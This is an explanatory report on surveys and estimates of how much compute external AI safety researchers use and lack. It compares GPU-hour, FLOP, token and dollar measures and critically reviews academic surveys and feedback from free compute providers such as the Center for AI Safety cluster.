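# Surveys and estimates of compute used by external AI safety researchers

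## What is counted as compute use and as unmet demand

Compute is the processing capacity used to train, run or study AI models. AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, often needs a lot of it. A researcher may run a model thousands of times to test its behaviour, record its internal activity to explain that behaviour, or train a model to have a fault and then study that fault. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. External safety researchers work outside the companies that build frontier models, in universities, in nonprofits or on their own, and have far less compute than those companies. Few people have tried to measure how much compute these researchers use or how much more they could use well, and those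 who tried did not all measure the same thing.

The group is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, including those on company teams. Its author looked at organisations' staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess for each organisation. This method tends to miss people who work alone. One commenter noticed that the author kept revising past years upward and suggested that the current figure was also too low, perhaps by 50 to 100%.

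### Where the compute comes from

Most academics use machines that an institution owns. In a survey of academic AI researchers, *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) found that 85% had no budget for rented machines. The institution may be the researcher's own university or a shared national service. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which runs Canada's service with regional partners, reports that the service has more than 20,000 users who are researchers. A few institutions provide machines for safety work in particular. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, gives safety researchers free time on its cluster, though according to its *Compute Cluster* page, new outside applicants must already hold a safety grant from the funder Schmidt Sciences.

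Researchers can also rent machines by the hour from a cloud company, which suits short bursts of heavy work or projects whose needs keep changing. Over several years, renting costs more than owning. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a machine with eight A100s (a common NVIDIA data-centre chip) costs under $200,000 to own, compared with roughly $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) attributes the high price to security and reliability standards that online commerce needs but basic research mostly doesn't.

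A researcher can also pay to query a model that runs on a company's own chips. Some companies subsidise this with credits. OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000, valid for twelve months, and Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists a similar sum from Anthropic. The researcher receives only the model's output, but interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, generally needs the weights (the numbers that make up the model). Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) notes that free accounts don't provide access to weights and training data, a central request from researchers who study AI. Some developers do publish their weights, but researchers then need GPUs to run the models. So $1,000 of credits is not interchangeable with $1,000 of GPU time, and a researcher can have plenty of one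 but too little of the other.

### Units that disagree

A GPU is the chip that does most AI work, and a GPU-hour is one GPU held by one user for one hour, whether it is busy or idle. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a decimal number, and a total in FLOP measures the amount of calculation in a job, whichever chip ran it. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures speed. Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, and companies usually charge by the token. Compute is also reported in dollars, which are the hardest of these units to interpret.

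In one hypothetical project, a university lab uses 1,000 GPU-hours on V100s, an old chip, which it already owns. In a second, a nonprofit rents H100s, a much newer chip, for 400 GPU-hours at $3 per GPU-hour. In a third, an independent researcher runs 300 million tokens through a company's model at $5 per million.

| Project | GPU-hours | Calculation, in V100-hours | Tokens bought | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
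| University lab | 1,000 | 1,000 | none | $0 |
| Nonprofit | 400 | about 3,200 | none | $1,200 |
| Independent researcher | unknown | unknown | 300 million | $1,500 |

The lab's project uses more GPU-hours than the nonprofit's but does less than a third as much computation, measured in FLOP. The independent researcher's project costs the most, but nobody outside the company can determine its GPU-hours or FLOP. Running a language model takes roughly two FLOP per token for each parameter (each of the model's adjustable numbers), so anyone can convert tokens to FLOP for a model of known size, but companies often keep the size secret.

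The table converts H100s to V100s using speed scores from the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Allocations and compute scheduling*, which rate the H100 about eight times as fast as the V100 at the 16-bit arithmetic that AI work mostly uses. Until 2023, the Canadian clusters treated all GPUs as equal when allocating time. They now measure use in "reference GPU units", which combine 32-bit speed (40%), 16-bit speed (40%) and memory (20%). An H100 counts as 12.2 units, an A100 with 40 GB of memory as 4.0, and a V100 as 2.2 or 2.6. In New Zealand, REANNZ's *What Is an Allocation?* counts an hour on an H100 as 162 units and an hour on an A100 as 36. An H100 is therefore worth about three A100s in Canada and four and a half in New Zealand. No single rate could be right for every job. For example, the Canadian scale counts an A100 as four of the older P100s, but an A100 can do about thirty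 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as a P100.

The lab's bill of $0 is realistic. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, warn that people who use machines already paid for may report no cost. The academics in their US survey reported lower spending than industry researchers but similar GPU-hours. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada values one reference unit for a year at $1,167 (presumably Canadian), including purchase and running costs. That is about $1.63 an hour for an H100, even when the user isn't billed.

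### Access, use, spending and unmet demand

Access is the compute a researcher could get, such as four GPUs for a few days at a time. Use is the compute the researcher's jobs took up, and spending is what somebody paid for it. Unmet demand is the additional compute that researchers would put to worthwhile use if they had it. A researcher or group can easily have a lot of one and little of another. A student with an account on a large free cluster but no experiment ready has wide access and no use. A group that uses its full share of the same cluster every week may have heavy use, no spending and a long list of runs it cannot start.

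Compute use can mean the hardware a job reserves or the hardware it works on. Canada's clusters count whatever a job keeps others from using, so a job that reserves four GPUs and works on one counts as using four. "Utilisation" likewise has two senses. For a cluster, it usually means the share of hours in which someone has reserved the chips, and for a chip, it means the share of its top speed that the work reaches. A cluster can therefore be fully reserved while its chips run far below their top speed.

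When an owner rations compute, records of use cannot show demand. For 2025, Canadian researchers asked for 43,862 reference units of GPU time and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada granted 13,673, or 31%. The share was 21% in 2024 and, according to the Alliance's *2022 resource allocations competition results*, 24% in 2022. A group that receives a third of its request will log about that much use, whether or not it had an important use for the rest. Recorded use mostly follows the supply of chips. Between 2024 and 2025, the clusters' GPU capacity roughly tripled and the amount granted rose by 172%, while requests rose by 83%.

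The missing 30,189 units may not all be unmet demand, because applicants paid nothing for the time. They had reason to ask for any run with the slightest chance of being useful, and anyone who expected to get a third of their request had reason to ask for triple what they needed. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada reports that applicants in most cases request more GPU time than they need and then underuse it. It mentions the difficulty of estimating but not the zero price, though either cause would produce much the same figures. Reviewers limit padding somewhat by looking at an applicant's technical case and past GPU use.

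Applications also miss some demand. The Canadian competition has a minimum request of 25 units, about two H100s for a year, and anyone who needs less must use whatever time is available. Other researchers choose their projects to avoid the shortage. One respondent told Gelles and colleagues, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Requests for free compute can therefore misstate true demand in either direction, and they seem more likely to overstate it among people who apply and understate it among people who don't.

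Survey questions measure demand for compute better when they include a price or a budget. Gelles and colleagues asked what researchers would buy first if their project's budget doubled, and only about a fifth chose compute, while many more chose hiring. A researcher who would gladly accept 10,000 free GPU-hours might buy only 2,000 at $2 each, because the same money could help pay an assistant. Either number could be reported as demand, so an estimate of unmet demand is hard to interpret unless its author says whether the compute is assumed to be free or paid for.

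### Estimating a project before it runs

A project that has not started has no usage record, so researchers and funders work from a formula:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

Suppose a group wants to train a language model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text. The usual rule for total training compute, given in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, is 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, uses two of the six, and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, uses four. The total is 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

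Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure, about 310 trillion FLOP/s for an A100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation, in the chip sense, is the fraction of that speed the job reaches. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that it stays well below 1 because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and few jobs divide neatly across all of a chip's parts. Large training runs typically manage 30 to 50%. With four A100s at 40%, the group gets 496 trillion useful FLOP each second and finishes in about 67 hours. That is roughly 269 GPU-hours, which would cost $538 at a hypothetical price of $2 per GPU-hour.

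Eight A100s would finish the run in half the time for the same money if utilisation held up, but it often drops as chips are added. Utilisation is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI cites an assumption of 10% for people who don't optimise hard, and at that rate the same run takes 1,075 GPU-hours and costs $2,150. Most of the PhD students Epoch informally asked had not tried to speed up their training. Leaving utilisation out altogether makes the estimate worse. Khandelwal and colleagues found that estimates assuming full speed were too optimistic by a factor of six.

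The formula also covers only one successful run, while real projects include crashed runs, wrong settings and failed experiments. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) compared the GPU use stated in 140 papers with what their first authors reported separately. In 46% of cases the author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 15% fewer. Respondents' comments pointed to experiments left out of the final paper as a reason for the higher figures.

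Applying the formula to every planned experiment and adding up the results gives a bottom-up estimate. This usually leaves out failed runs, because nobody plans them. A top-down estimate starts from a fixed budget or cluster and divides it among the expected users. For example, a cluster of 256 A100s, the size CAIS once gave for its own, provides about 2.24 million GPU-hours a year, or about 15,000 each for 150 people. With 300 people, each gets half as much, even if their experiments need the same amount of compute as before. People sometimes quote top-down estimates as measures of need, although they measure supply.

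### What each kind of evidence can answer

Surveys are the only way to learn what compute researchers can get, what they gave up on and what they would do with more, but the answers depend on memory and on how the questions are worded. Usage records are more precise but cover less. They show how many GPU-hours people reserved on one cluster, and sometimes how heavily the GPUs were used, but they miss anything a researcher ran elsewhere.

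The main source for how much compute a single piece of work used is what its authors reported, but many report only hardware. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers on language processing and could extract the type and number of GPUs from about 15% of those published in 2020 and 49% of those from 2025. They call the result reported capability, not consumption, since eight GPUs might have run for an afternoon or for a month. Papers that also give hours or dollars are much more useful, though their totals may still cover only the published runs.

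Grant sizes show what a funder was willing to pay and, at best, what it thought a project needed. Timed runs on real chips show whether the formula is reliable for a given model and machine. Almost all evidence on unmet demand comes from surveys and applications, in which researchers describe compute they have not yet had access to.

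## Surveys of academic AI researchers

Most of the quoted figures on how much compute academic AI researchers have, and how often they run short, come from three surveys. At first glance, one suggests that compute is a secondary concern, while the other two suggest that most researchers feel short of it. All three covered AI research in general, so they are only indirect evidence about safety research.

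### Whom the surveys reached

Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran the largest of the three surveys in June and July 2022. They collected email addresses for 27,172 US-affiliated authors who had published in one of 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Most were academics, so the team added 3,894 people in industry AI jobs, found through LinkedIn. The survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. The paper gives no response rate, but if everyone on the list was invited, fewer than 2% responded. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia and most of the rest in industry.

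*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 312 people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Lee and colleagues emailed the survey to members of the field's main professional society and posted it on Twitter. Students made up 38.5% of respondents, postdocs and professors about a third, and industry researchers a quarter. Nobody from Africa answered. The answers date from July 2021, eleven months before CSET's. The survey grew out of a working group formed over worries about energy use and unequal access in the field. Lee and colleagues say that their sample is not representative.

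Khandelwal and colleagues had a narrower purpose, which was to find out what hardware academics typically have so that they could time model training on it. For three weeks in April 2024, they distributed a questionnaire by word of mouth, on Twitter and in Slack channels shared by several universities. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them PhD students. This recruitment did not produce a random sample, and even a random sample of 50 would leave a figure such as 66% uncertain by about 13 percentage points in either direction.

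### The hardware academics can reach

Lee and colleagues asked respondents roughly how many GPUs were available to them or, if they ran a lab, to each researcher in it. Of the 229 who gave a number, 62% had fewer than eight. The reported total was about 11,200 GPUs. Fifteen people (6.6%) accounted for 85.6% of it, and the highest answer, 3,000, made up more than a quarter. The average was 49 GPUs, but almost nobody in the sample reported a number close to that.

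That concentration figure needs care because "available" could mean every chip in a company's shared cluster, and two colleagues on the same cluster might each have counted all of it. The 15 people therefore had wide access but may not have been heavy users. A similar concentration appears in published work, though. Chen and colleagues found that in each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of NLP papers had between 84% and 90% of all the GPU capability that papers reported.

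Khandelwal and colleagues asked which GPUs people could use and for how long. Their typical respondent could use four GPUs for days on a single experiment. Better-supplied respondents could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. The most common GPUs were the RTX 3090, a desktop card that then cost about $1,300, the A6000 workstation card and the A100. Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s. Four A100s running for five days provide 480 GPU-hours. That would be enough for the 1-billion-parameter training run worked through earlier if the code ran at 40% of peak speed, but well short of enough at 10%.

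A count of GPUs also doesn't show how awkward they can be to use. One respondent reported waiting two or three days for a turn, and another said that waits grow much longer near deadlines. Few respondents had any budget for cloud computing, so most could not rent GPUs to avoid the wait. At 41% of respondents' institutions, a job could not run across more than one machine, which limits the size of the model it can handle. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer, while a respondent in Switzerland was looking forward to 10,000 H100s for the country's universities.

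Other evidence agrees with the small survey's figure of four GPUs. Hao and colleagues also found a median of four GPUs in accepted papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. In Chen and colleagues' data, the median NLP paper that reported its hardware in 2025 had a peak 16-bit speed of 1,248 trillion FLOP/s, the rated speed of four A100s. Both sets of papers include some from industry and exclude the many papers that don't report their hardware.

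Whether academics have less compute than industry researchers depends on the measure. In CSET's survey, academics spent less than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project of the past five years, but used a similar number of GPU-hours. The difference in hours was not significant (p = .200, meaning that if the two groups were alike, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in five). Gelles and colleagues trust the hours more than the dollars because more respondents could report them (332 compared with 261) and because 82% of academics, compared with 52% of industry researchers, used on-premises machines. Lee and colleagues also found no significant gap between academia and industry in the number of GPUs, and attributed the apparent difference to a few extreme cases.

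Neither result shows that academia and industry have equal compute. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics' GPU-hours may come from cheaper, slower chips. Chen and colleagues multiplied the number of chips by their speed, and on that measure papers with industry authors reported markedly more hardware, even after they adjusted for year, conference and topic. Surveys also include very few people from the few companies that train the largest models. The typical industry researcher may have no more compute than the typical professor while a few companies have thousands of times as much.

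### How often a shortage gets in the way

In CSET's best-known result, 90% of respondents rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" very or extremely important to the success of the project they considered their most significant contribution of the past five years. The share was 52% for "large amounts of compute" and 51% for "unique data". The phrasing favours talent, because hardly any researcher would call skill unimportant to their best work, whereas someone whose project depended completely on two GPUs could truthfully say that it had not needed large amounts of compute.

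The question about a doubled budget allows a clearer comparison because respondents had to pick one thing. 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, about a fifth would buy compute, and about a fifth would spend the money on data.

Gelles and colleagues also asked respondents how often in the past two years a lack of compute, data or available researchers had led them to reject, revise or abandon a project. On average, respondents rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. They revised projects for lack of compute about as often as for lack of researchers, but less often than for lack of data. Still, 76% had revised a project for lack of compute at least "sometimes", though 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

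Lee and colleagues asked more directly whether, in the last year, a lack of computational resources had kept people from running experiments important to one of their projects. 57.4% said yes and 36.2% said no. About a third often or always failed to reproduce earlier results because they lacked compute, and students had this problem significantly more than researchers at large companies. In the past three years, 30% had received a review that asked for experiments beyond their budget, and most of them thought the request unjustified. One of CSET's respondents similarly complained that reviewers reject papers for limited experiments when researchers lacked the compute to run more.

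In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 66% of respondents rated their satisfaction with their GPU access at 3 out of 5 or lower. The description for 3 was "I can run many but not all experiments that I wish to", and only a 1 meant that most experiments were out of reach. The scale also covers both how many experiments respondents could run and how long they had to wait. Someone who could run everything after a long wait might reasonably have chosen 2 or 4, because both descriptions mention waiting. The 66% is best read as the share of respondents who had to leave at least some experiments undone or who often had trouble running them.

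### Why CSET's results look different

Much of the apparent disagreement between the surveys comes from how their questions were worded. CSET's headline findings compare compute with talent and data. Lee et al. and Khandelwal et al. asked only about compute, so respondents could not say they would rather have another colleague than another GPU. A fairer comparison would use only questions about compute alone.

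| Survey | What respondents reported | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelles and colleagues | Revised a project for lack of compute at least "sometimes" | Past two years | 76% |
| Gelles and colleagues | Rejected a project for lack of compute, however rarely | Past two years | 57% |
| Lee and colleagues | Could not run important experiments | Past year | 57% |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Satisfaction of 3 out of 5 or lower | At the time | 66% |

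CSET's respondents look about as constrained as everyone else on these questions. The comparison is rough, since a researcher can revise a project by switching to a smaller model with little loss, and the 57% in the second row includes people who rejected projects only rarely. Still, if three-quarters of a group sometimes change their plans for lack of compute, most of the group would presumably use more if they had it.

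Another CSET question shows how much wording affects the same respondents' answers. Gelles and colleagues listed five things the government might provide and let people tick all that they would find useful. Grants came first with 325 ticks and compute second with 268, which is at least half of everyone who took part. So about half would welcome compute from the government, but only a fifth would buy it first. These answers are compatible because a shortage of compute can be common even though a shortage of good people is worse.

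Differences in sampling probably also contribute, but it is hard to say how much. A survey that spreads through social media under a heading about compute will tend to attract people with a grievance about compute. CSET instead wrote to a list of authors, which reduces this bias, though a response rate of perhaps 2% leaves plenty of room for it. The one direct check is a set of 47 extra responses that CSET collected through personal networks. CSET reports that adding them changed none of the core results, but 47 responses were too few to change them much. Even if all 47 had rated large amounts of compute very important, the share giving that rating would have risen only from 52% to about 56%. Comparing the 47 with the original sample would be a better test, but CSET has not released the raw data.

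The samples also differ by field. CSET's survey covered computer vision, robotics and other branches of AI as well as language, whereas everyone in Lee and colleagues' survey worked in NLP. Gelles and colleagues list people who build language models among several groups with distinctive needs, but too few took part to draw many conclusions about them. Including students may also affect the results, since PhD students don't usually hire anyone and so have less reason to think of talent as something to spend a budget on. However, Lee and colleagues found no significant differences by seniority in access to GPUs or in being unable to run experiments.

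OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 cannot explain the difference between the two surveys, because both came before it. CSET collected its answers a few months before the release. Lee and colleagues, who found more than half of their respondents blocked, collected theirs even earlier.

Timing could account for part of the gap between CSET's results and those of Khandelwal and colleagues. Hao and colleagues counted papers at eight leading conferences and found that the share on foundation models rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Anyone repeating CSET's survey now would reach many more people working on foundation models, and the answers might well be gloomier. CSET's respondents did not expect this shift. Of them, 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven AI progress over the past decade, but only 40% said the same of the next one, while the figure for better algorithms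 rose from 31% to 53%. *The AI innovation race*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, notes that CSET itself warned of self-interest in such answers, and people who design algorithms for a living have a reason to expect algorithms to matter. Khandelwal and colleagues thought their satisfaction results were similar to what Lee and colleagues had found in 2021, which is weak evidence against a big change because the two surveys asked different people different questions.

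### Projects chosen to fit the machines

In AIhub's 2024 interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?*, Rebecca Gelles and Ronnie Kinoshita of CSET say they had expected compute to be the top constraint and were surprised that it was not. They concluded that academics who lack compute "have already figured out how to work without it", by settling into subfields and projects that need little. The respondent quoted earlier, who deliberately picked projects that a lack of compute would not block, also thought there were enough such projects to fill several lifetimes.

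*Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) summarises two days of discussion among AI researchers and research computing specialists. The participants thought that academics had resigned themselves to limited resources and chose research that those resources could support. This was partly because a lab with its own small cluster can count on it before a conference deadline, and its students graduate on time, whereas a larger shared machine takes effort to learn and may have a queue. The workshop's purpose was to plan national computing resources for AI research, so its participants had some reason to stress the drawbacks of limited computing.

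CSET's data fit this account. The more GPU-hours people had used on their biggest project, the more they worried that a lack of compute would limit their future contributions, and the more often they had changed their plans because they lacked compute. Academics with the highest use worried most, although so few people were at the extremes that Gelles and colleagues merged the top two categories, which together cover everything above 50,000 GPU-hours. Light users complained the least, whereas one would expect them to complain the most if they had simply lacked compute.

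The same pattern could also arise because some research needs little compute. A person who proves theorems about learning algorithms uses few GPU-hours and worries little about GPUs. CSET's figures cannot separate such people from those who wanted to train large models but gave up on the idea, because both groups would report low use and low concern.

In Lee and colleagues' survey, researchers at small companies reported some of the lowest GPU counts but had the least trouble running their experiments. They may have attempted less demanding work, or been able to rent machines when they needed them. Either way, a researcher's GPU count is a poor guide to whether they feel short of GPUs.

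Adaptation does less to explain why the surveys seem to disagree. Lee and colleagues' respondents had just as much reason to choose projects that fit their compute, and most of them still hit a limit within the year. Adaptation could explain the disagreement only if CSET's sample contained more people who had adapted. That is possible, given its mix of fields, but the disagreement would then be due to differences in sampling.

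These surveys may miss some unmet demand for compute, because researchers can reject a project for lack of compute only if they first consider it. Someone who moved into a low-compute subfield six years ago can truthfully answer "never", as can someone with all the GPUs they want. The 43% of respondents in CSET's survey who had never rejected a project include both groups, in unknown proportions. Lee and colleagues' question has the same gap because it covers only experiments within existing projects. A better test would ask researchers what they would work on with ten times the compute, or follow them before and after they got it. None of the three surveys did either. Gelles and Kinoshita acknowledged to AIhub that more compute might still help the next group of researchers or open up problems that are now out of reach.

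Gelles and colleagues point out that heavy users are probably the most eager to seek out new compute and the most ready to use it, so offering it to everyone could widen the gap between them and lighter users.

### Surveys since 2024

The largest survey since then is by Hao and colleagues, who questioned 229 first authors about 312 papers between September and December 2024. (By coincidence, Lee and colleagues had 312 respondents, of whom 229 gave GPU counts.) In each year, roughly half or more of the projects used one to four GPUs. The survey is useful for seeing how much compute finished projects used, but it could not have detected much unmet demand. Only people with a completed, publicly available paper could take part, which excluded projects abandoned for lack of compute, and Hao and colleagues did not ask whether authors had wanted more.

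Surveys conducted later are narrower. In 2025, the *CU Research Computing AI/ML Survey* asked researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder what they knew about AI and how they used it, to help the university plan its support and hardware. Its organisers think the results may apply elsewhere, but the survey covers only one campus.

Estimates of academic hardware depend heavily on the 50 people who answered Khandelwal and colleagues' survey in April 2024. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, which the Computing Community Consortium published in November 2026, still repeats the survey's figures of four GPUs and 85% without a cloud budget, and calls for new surveys of the field. This picture of academic hardware may not be very outdated, since Chen and colleagues found that A100-class chips were still the most common in NLP papers from 2025, although some papers used H100-class chips. What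 academics want to run has probably changed more than the hardware they own, but there is little recent evidence about this.

### What carries over to safety research

Of the survey findings, the hardware figures apply best to safety researchers. A safety researcher at a university uses the same departmental machines and campus clusters as other AI researchers there, so one to eight GPUs for days or weeks is a sensible first guess. Researchers with access to a cluster reserved for safety work, such as the Center for AI Safety's, are an exception.

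The surveys provide almost no data on safety researchers outside universities. CSET said its survey would include the nonprofit sector, but 408 of the 410 complete responses came from people in academia, industry and government. Its list of authors included only those affiliated with a US institution, which would have excluded most people who work alone. Khandelwal and colleagues asked about "your university's compute cluster", a question an independent researcher could not sensibly answer.

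CSET's ranking of talent above compute is riskier to apply to safety researchers. Much safety research is on large language models, which need far more memory and processing than the typical AI project of 2022. Micah Musser, the lead author of CSET's report, argued in an opinion piece that policy should serve the whole AI field and not "just a few important but anomalous language models". The survey respondents most like safety researchers are the heavy compute users, who worried most about compute and more often chose it as their top budget priority.

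Safety researchers may also find it harder to pick projects that fit their machines. Researchers developing a general training method can often try it on a small model first, but those studying deception in capable models need a model that can deceive. One of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents could not fit any model above 7 billion parameters because their institution's machines were not connected to each other. Researchers with limited hardware can instead study small models and hope that the findings hold for larger ones, work on theory, or test a company's model through its paid interface. If many safety researchers have already made one of these choices, a survey of their current needs will understate how much compute they could use, as CSET's survey may have done for the same reason.

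Many academic AI researchers use GPUs for tasks that are also common in safety work. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 57% used them to analyse models, the answer closest to interpretability, and between 70% and 80% used them for tasks such as running models or fine-tuning them (training an existing model further). Only 17% trained models from scratch on large datasets, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters. Neither this survey nor the one by Lee and colleagues covered spending on companies' paid interfaces, which can be the main cost of an evaluation. Both would therefore record almost no compute use for a researcher who has no GPUs but spends heavily on them.

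Prolific's recent *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development* reports that 15% of practitioners named compute and other resources as their biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment work. Human feedback came first with 30%, ahead of evaluation and gaps in theory. Prolific's business is supplying human feedback, so it benefits from this result. The question asked only for the biggest bottleneck, so the 15% excludes anyone who considered compute a close second.

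## Surveys of AI safety researchers

Many surveys of AI safety researchers have covered their careers, opinions and personalities, but very few have covered compute. The exceptions are a 2022 form, whose results seem not to have been published, and feedback that two providers of free compute collected from their users.

### The 2022 form

In February 2022, Lauro Langosco posted *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a site for research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The post linked to a short form about how much extra compute might speed up people's research. Langosco wanted to know whether there was enough demand for a non-university organisation to run a compute cluster for academic alignment groups and independent researchers.

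Langosco argued that groups outside industry were spending many hours maintaining small numbers of servers. University bureaucracy made it hard to buy equipment or pay engineers well, and each group was too small to benefit from economies of scale. A central organisation could avoid both problems and run a larger cluster than a single lab could. It could also help independent researchers, some of whom had no access to GPUs with enough memory for large models. But Langosco didn't know anyone willing to run the organisation and was unsure about demand, since some groups already had large university clusters.

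The post drew four comments on LessWrong. One commenter advised against owning a cluster and suggested paying researchers' cloud bills instead, partly because some researchers could not afford the fees that came with using chips Google lent for free. Langosco was mostly persuaded, and replied that a shared cluster now seemed much less urgent, though still safer in the longer run. EleutherAI, a research group that already had a lot of compute, also offered some with minimal bureaucracy.

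Langosco does not appear to have published any results, or the number of responses. Results would have been hard to interpret, because almost anyone who runs experiments could truthfully answer that more compute would be useful.

A month later, the funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant for something close to what Langosco had proposed. According to Good Ventures' grant page, *Hofvarpnir Studios*, the organisation of that name received $1,443,540 over three years to build and maintain a cluster for Jacob Steinhardt's lab and researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. The page does not mention the form, so there is no sign that the responses influenced the decision.

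### Feedback collected by providers

The most quoted figures on safety researchers' need for compute come from the Center for AI Safety's survey of users of its free cluster, reported in its year-in-review newsletter, *AISN #28* (2023). Of the labs that responded, 70% said their project would not have been possible "in its current scope" without the cluster, and the other 30% said the cluster significantly accelerated their research.

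These figures can't measure demand across the field, because CAIS surveyed only people who already had access to its cluster. The survey left out labs that CAIS had turned away, labs that had never heard of the cluster, and labs that had enough GPUs of their own. The results therefore don't show what share of the safety researchers short of compute were using the cluster.

CAIS also ran the survey of its own cluster's users, which may have biased the results. Labs that hoped to keep their free access had a reason to answer favorably, and CAIS had a reason to publish favorable answers in a newsletter that ended with an appeal for donations. That doesn't mean anyone exaggerated, but no lab in the published results reported that the cluster made little difference, which is surprising for any free service. The survey may not have offered that answer, or the labs that would have chosen it may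 not have replied.

The newsletter mentions around 200 users and 63 projects but not how many labs responded. At least ten labs must have responded for the figure to be 70% to the nearest percentage point, and if only ten did, one changed answer would move it by ten points. The phrase "in its current scope" is also vague, because a lab could choose that answer whether it would otherwise have run the same experiment on a smaller model or had to give up entirely.

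Some safety labs evidently did work in 2023 that they could not have done on the same scale without the cluster, so there was some unmet demand for compute before it opened. The survey does not show how large that demand was in GPU-hours, or how much of it remained afterwards.

A smaller pilot in Germany has similar problems but gives more detail. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a server with eight A6000 GPUs that let researchers examine the inner workings of language models remotely. The team advertised it by email and on Discord, received 29 applications from around Europe, and chose 16 people, partly because they said they needed heavy computation. Everyone who gave feedback wanted continued access. About half estimated that the service saved them 10 to 30% of their time, a third estimated 30 to 50%, and one person estimated more.

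Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback. The reported percentages, such as 83.3% and 33%, would fit six respondents. The participants' usage is more informative than their ratings. They were selected for needing a lot of compute, but they only occasionally used the server's 70-billion-parameter model, which took up five of the eight GPUs. They mostly worked with models that need little compute: one with 8 billion parameters, and GPT-2 small, which has 124 million and would run on an ordinary laptop. The pilot lasted just over six weeks, so some of them may still have been learning the system.

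The American service on which the pilot was based instead measured need by surveying published papers. *NNsight and NDIF* reports that the survey found a growing gap in research on the internals of large models. The gap could reflect a shortage of compute, but it could also mean that researchers found small models easier to study or more interesting.

### Surveys about other things

Several broader surveys covered the relevant researchers but published nothing about how much compute those researchers had or wanted. In March 2022, a survey of alignment researchers' tools and working habits received 22 responses. In the published quotations about what slowed them down, respondents mentioned slow coding, difficult mathematics and having more ideas than they could organise, but not a lack of compute. This is weak evidence that compute was not a problem, because there were few respondents and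 several did mainly theoretical work.

AI Safety Support, a nonprofit, had surveyed people interested in the field a year earlier. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* summarises what they felt they lacked, including funding, jobs and reading lists, but doesn't cover compute. Many respondents were probably not researchers, since the survey's organiser estimated in a comment that half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The organiser also recalled that between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted help that already existed but that they didn't know about. If the same is true of compute, some reported shortages could be fixed by telling people what they can apply for. Another commenter offered to privately share a survey of "pain points" that included in-person interviews with leading safety researchers. That survey may have covered compute,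 but the comment doesn't include its results.

The largest sample of alignment researchers comes from AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, published in 2024. About 125 people answered questions about their personality, moral values and views of the field. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) and interpretability, both of which usually involve running models, and least enthusiastic about theory. The write-up includes no question about the resources they had for this work. Some respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, so the sample was not limited to external researchers.

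Training programmes often survey their participants. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports on 63 people in MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. The obstacles it highlights include mentorship, funding and publication record. MATS reimbursed computing costs, so participants had less reason than most researchers to report compute as an obstacle. In a later survey, MATS asked 123 former participants about their jobs, funding and publications, and warned that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

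In late 2025, MATS also interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that safety organisations were held back by a lack of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. This resembles CSET's finding that AI researchers worry more about talent than compute. However, the interviews were about how to improve the supply of talent, so interviewees were unlikely to name compute as the main constraint.

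In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 32 of whom did mainly technical work. They asked what prevented people from doing research with human subjects. The top barrier was lack of time, followed by lack of funding, and compute was not among the barriers they listed. One interviewee estimated that computational research costs less than $1,000 per paper.

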